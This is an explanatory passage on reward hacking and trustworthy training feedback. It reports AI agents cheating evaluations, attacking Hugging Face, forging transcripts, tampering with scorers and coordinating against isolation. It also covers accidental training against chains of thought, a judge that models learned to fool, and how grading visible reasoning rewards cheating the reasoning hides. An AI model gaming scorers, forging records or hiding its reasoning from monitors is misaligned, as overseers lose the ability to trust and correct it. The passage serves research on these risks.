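METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a success accepts a reward that the designers didn't intend. Counting it as a failure is METR's standard method, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding it treats the result as missing, which leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data. These gaps occur where the model cheated, so they aren't random.

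A training program has to make the same choice about each suspicious response. METR's numbers come from an evaluation, though, so they don't show how training would change the cheating rate. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect that rate.

In July 2026, some agents in another evaluation went much further to get a passing score and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into programs and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attackers' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon found a way to calculate any flag without breaking into the program,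 but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

The agents therefore looked for ways to replace the target program, forge their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. They shared what they learned on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around.

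This complicates the earlier calculation of how often to audit, in which a model gives up a trick once audits remove its advantage. The agents here believed the scorer would catch a stolen flag, so they tried to fool it. Those with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass, so no audit rate could have made honesty rewarding.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. This is consistent with METR's account, since an agent that can't do a task can still pass by manipulating the scorer. But the incident happened during testing, so it doesn't show whether training had rewarded these models for manipulating scorers.

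### Which feedback developers can trust

Trusted feedback has to come from something that training hasn't taught the model to manipulate. One candidate is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, developers get information that a verdict on its final answer doesn't contain.

That information becomes less reliable if the reward depends on it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, a successful trick earns 1, and a grader that can read the reasoning gives 0 to any response that mentions the trick:

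| Response | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trick, with the plan written down | 0 | 1 |
| Trick, with no mention of the plan | 1 | 1 |

If the grader has access to the model's reasoning, training favours cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, training rewards cheating equally whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so developers can still find some of it by reading the reasoning. They then have to repair the task or the grader, because hiding the reasoning doesn't reduce the reward for cheating.

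One practice METR finds reassuring is that OpenAI refrains from training against the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. These are recommendations, so some training runs may not follow them.

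Keeping a model's reasoning away from the reward function is also easy to get wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses at Anthropic. In the largest, according to Anthropic, it accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. This affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed the chains of thought in far fewer episodes, near the end of training for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding that error.

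An exposure of 8% could matter if the reward function penalised visible reasoning that mentioned a trick. With a penalty of 1, tricks with a written plan would earn 0.08 less on average than tricks without one. In the simple training model used earlier, the odds of leaving out the plan would grow by a factor of e^0.08 each round, making them about 55 times as high after 50 rounds. Real training is less simple, and the effect would disappear if the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

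A stronger judge isn't automatically trustworthy either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model using judges that reason before giving a verdict, then scored it with a separate "gold" judge whose verdicts they treated as correct. The model's outputs fooled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and METR takes the fact that OpenAI detected and reported it as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But if future models misbehave much less often in tests, METR says it could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. A low rate of observed cheating is consistent with both honest models and models that hide their cheating well. All such evidence is weaker if a model acts differently when it believes it is unobserved.

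OpenAI has since added checks on the evidence itself. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt to do so. It will have access to training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring systems, and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not to remove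 a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Using a theory whose assumptions don't hold

A theory can still help developers design a system that violates some of its assumptions. For example, real checkers' errors aren't random in the sense that the corrections for random errors require. But Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics when researchers first estimated the error rates from a sample of labelled responses, then applied such corrections to real reward models.

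Everitt and colleagues' algorithm for decoupled feedback is far too slow to use in practice, but the idea behind it led to decoupled approval, which reduced tampering in a simulated world.

Theory can also help developers decide what to measure. J depends on both kinds of error, so it can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report both error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and track a trusted reward alongside the training reward. The final measurement matters because J can collapse during training, as in the earlier example of a trigger that takes over.

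Some useful remedies don't depend on learning theory. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that strengthened the graders for software agents against known exploits. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But each environment requires separate work, and the project mostly tested agents that had already finished training.

Impossibility results are often easier to apply than guarantees because they require only that developers can't rule out the bad case, while a guarantee's assumptions must hold in the real system. For example, Moya and colleagues' proof that developers can't identify accepted errors from verdicts alone applies to any training run in which they have no other information about whether the accepted responses are right, regardless of how often the checker is wrong.
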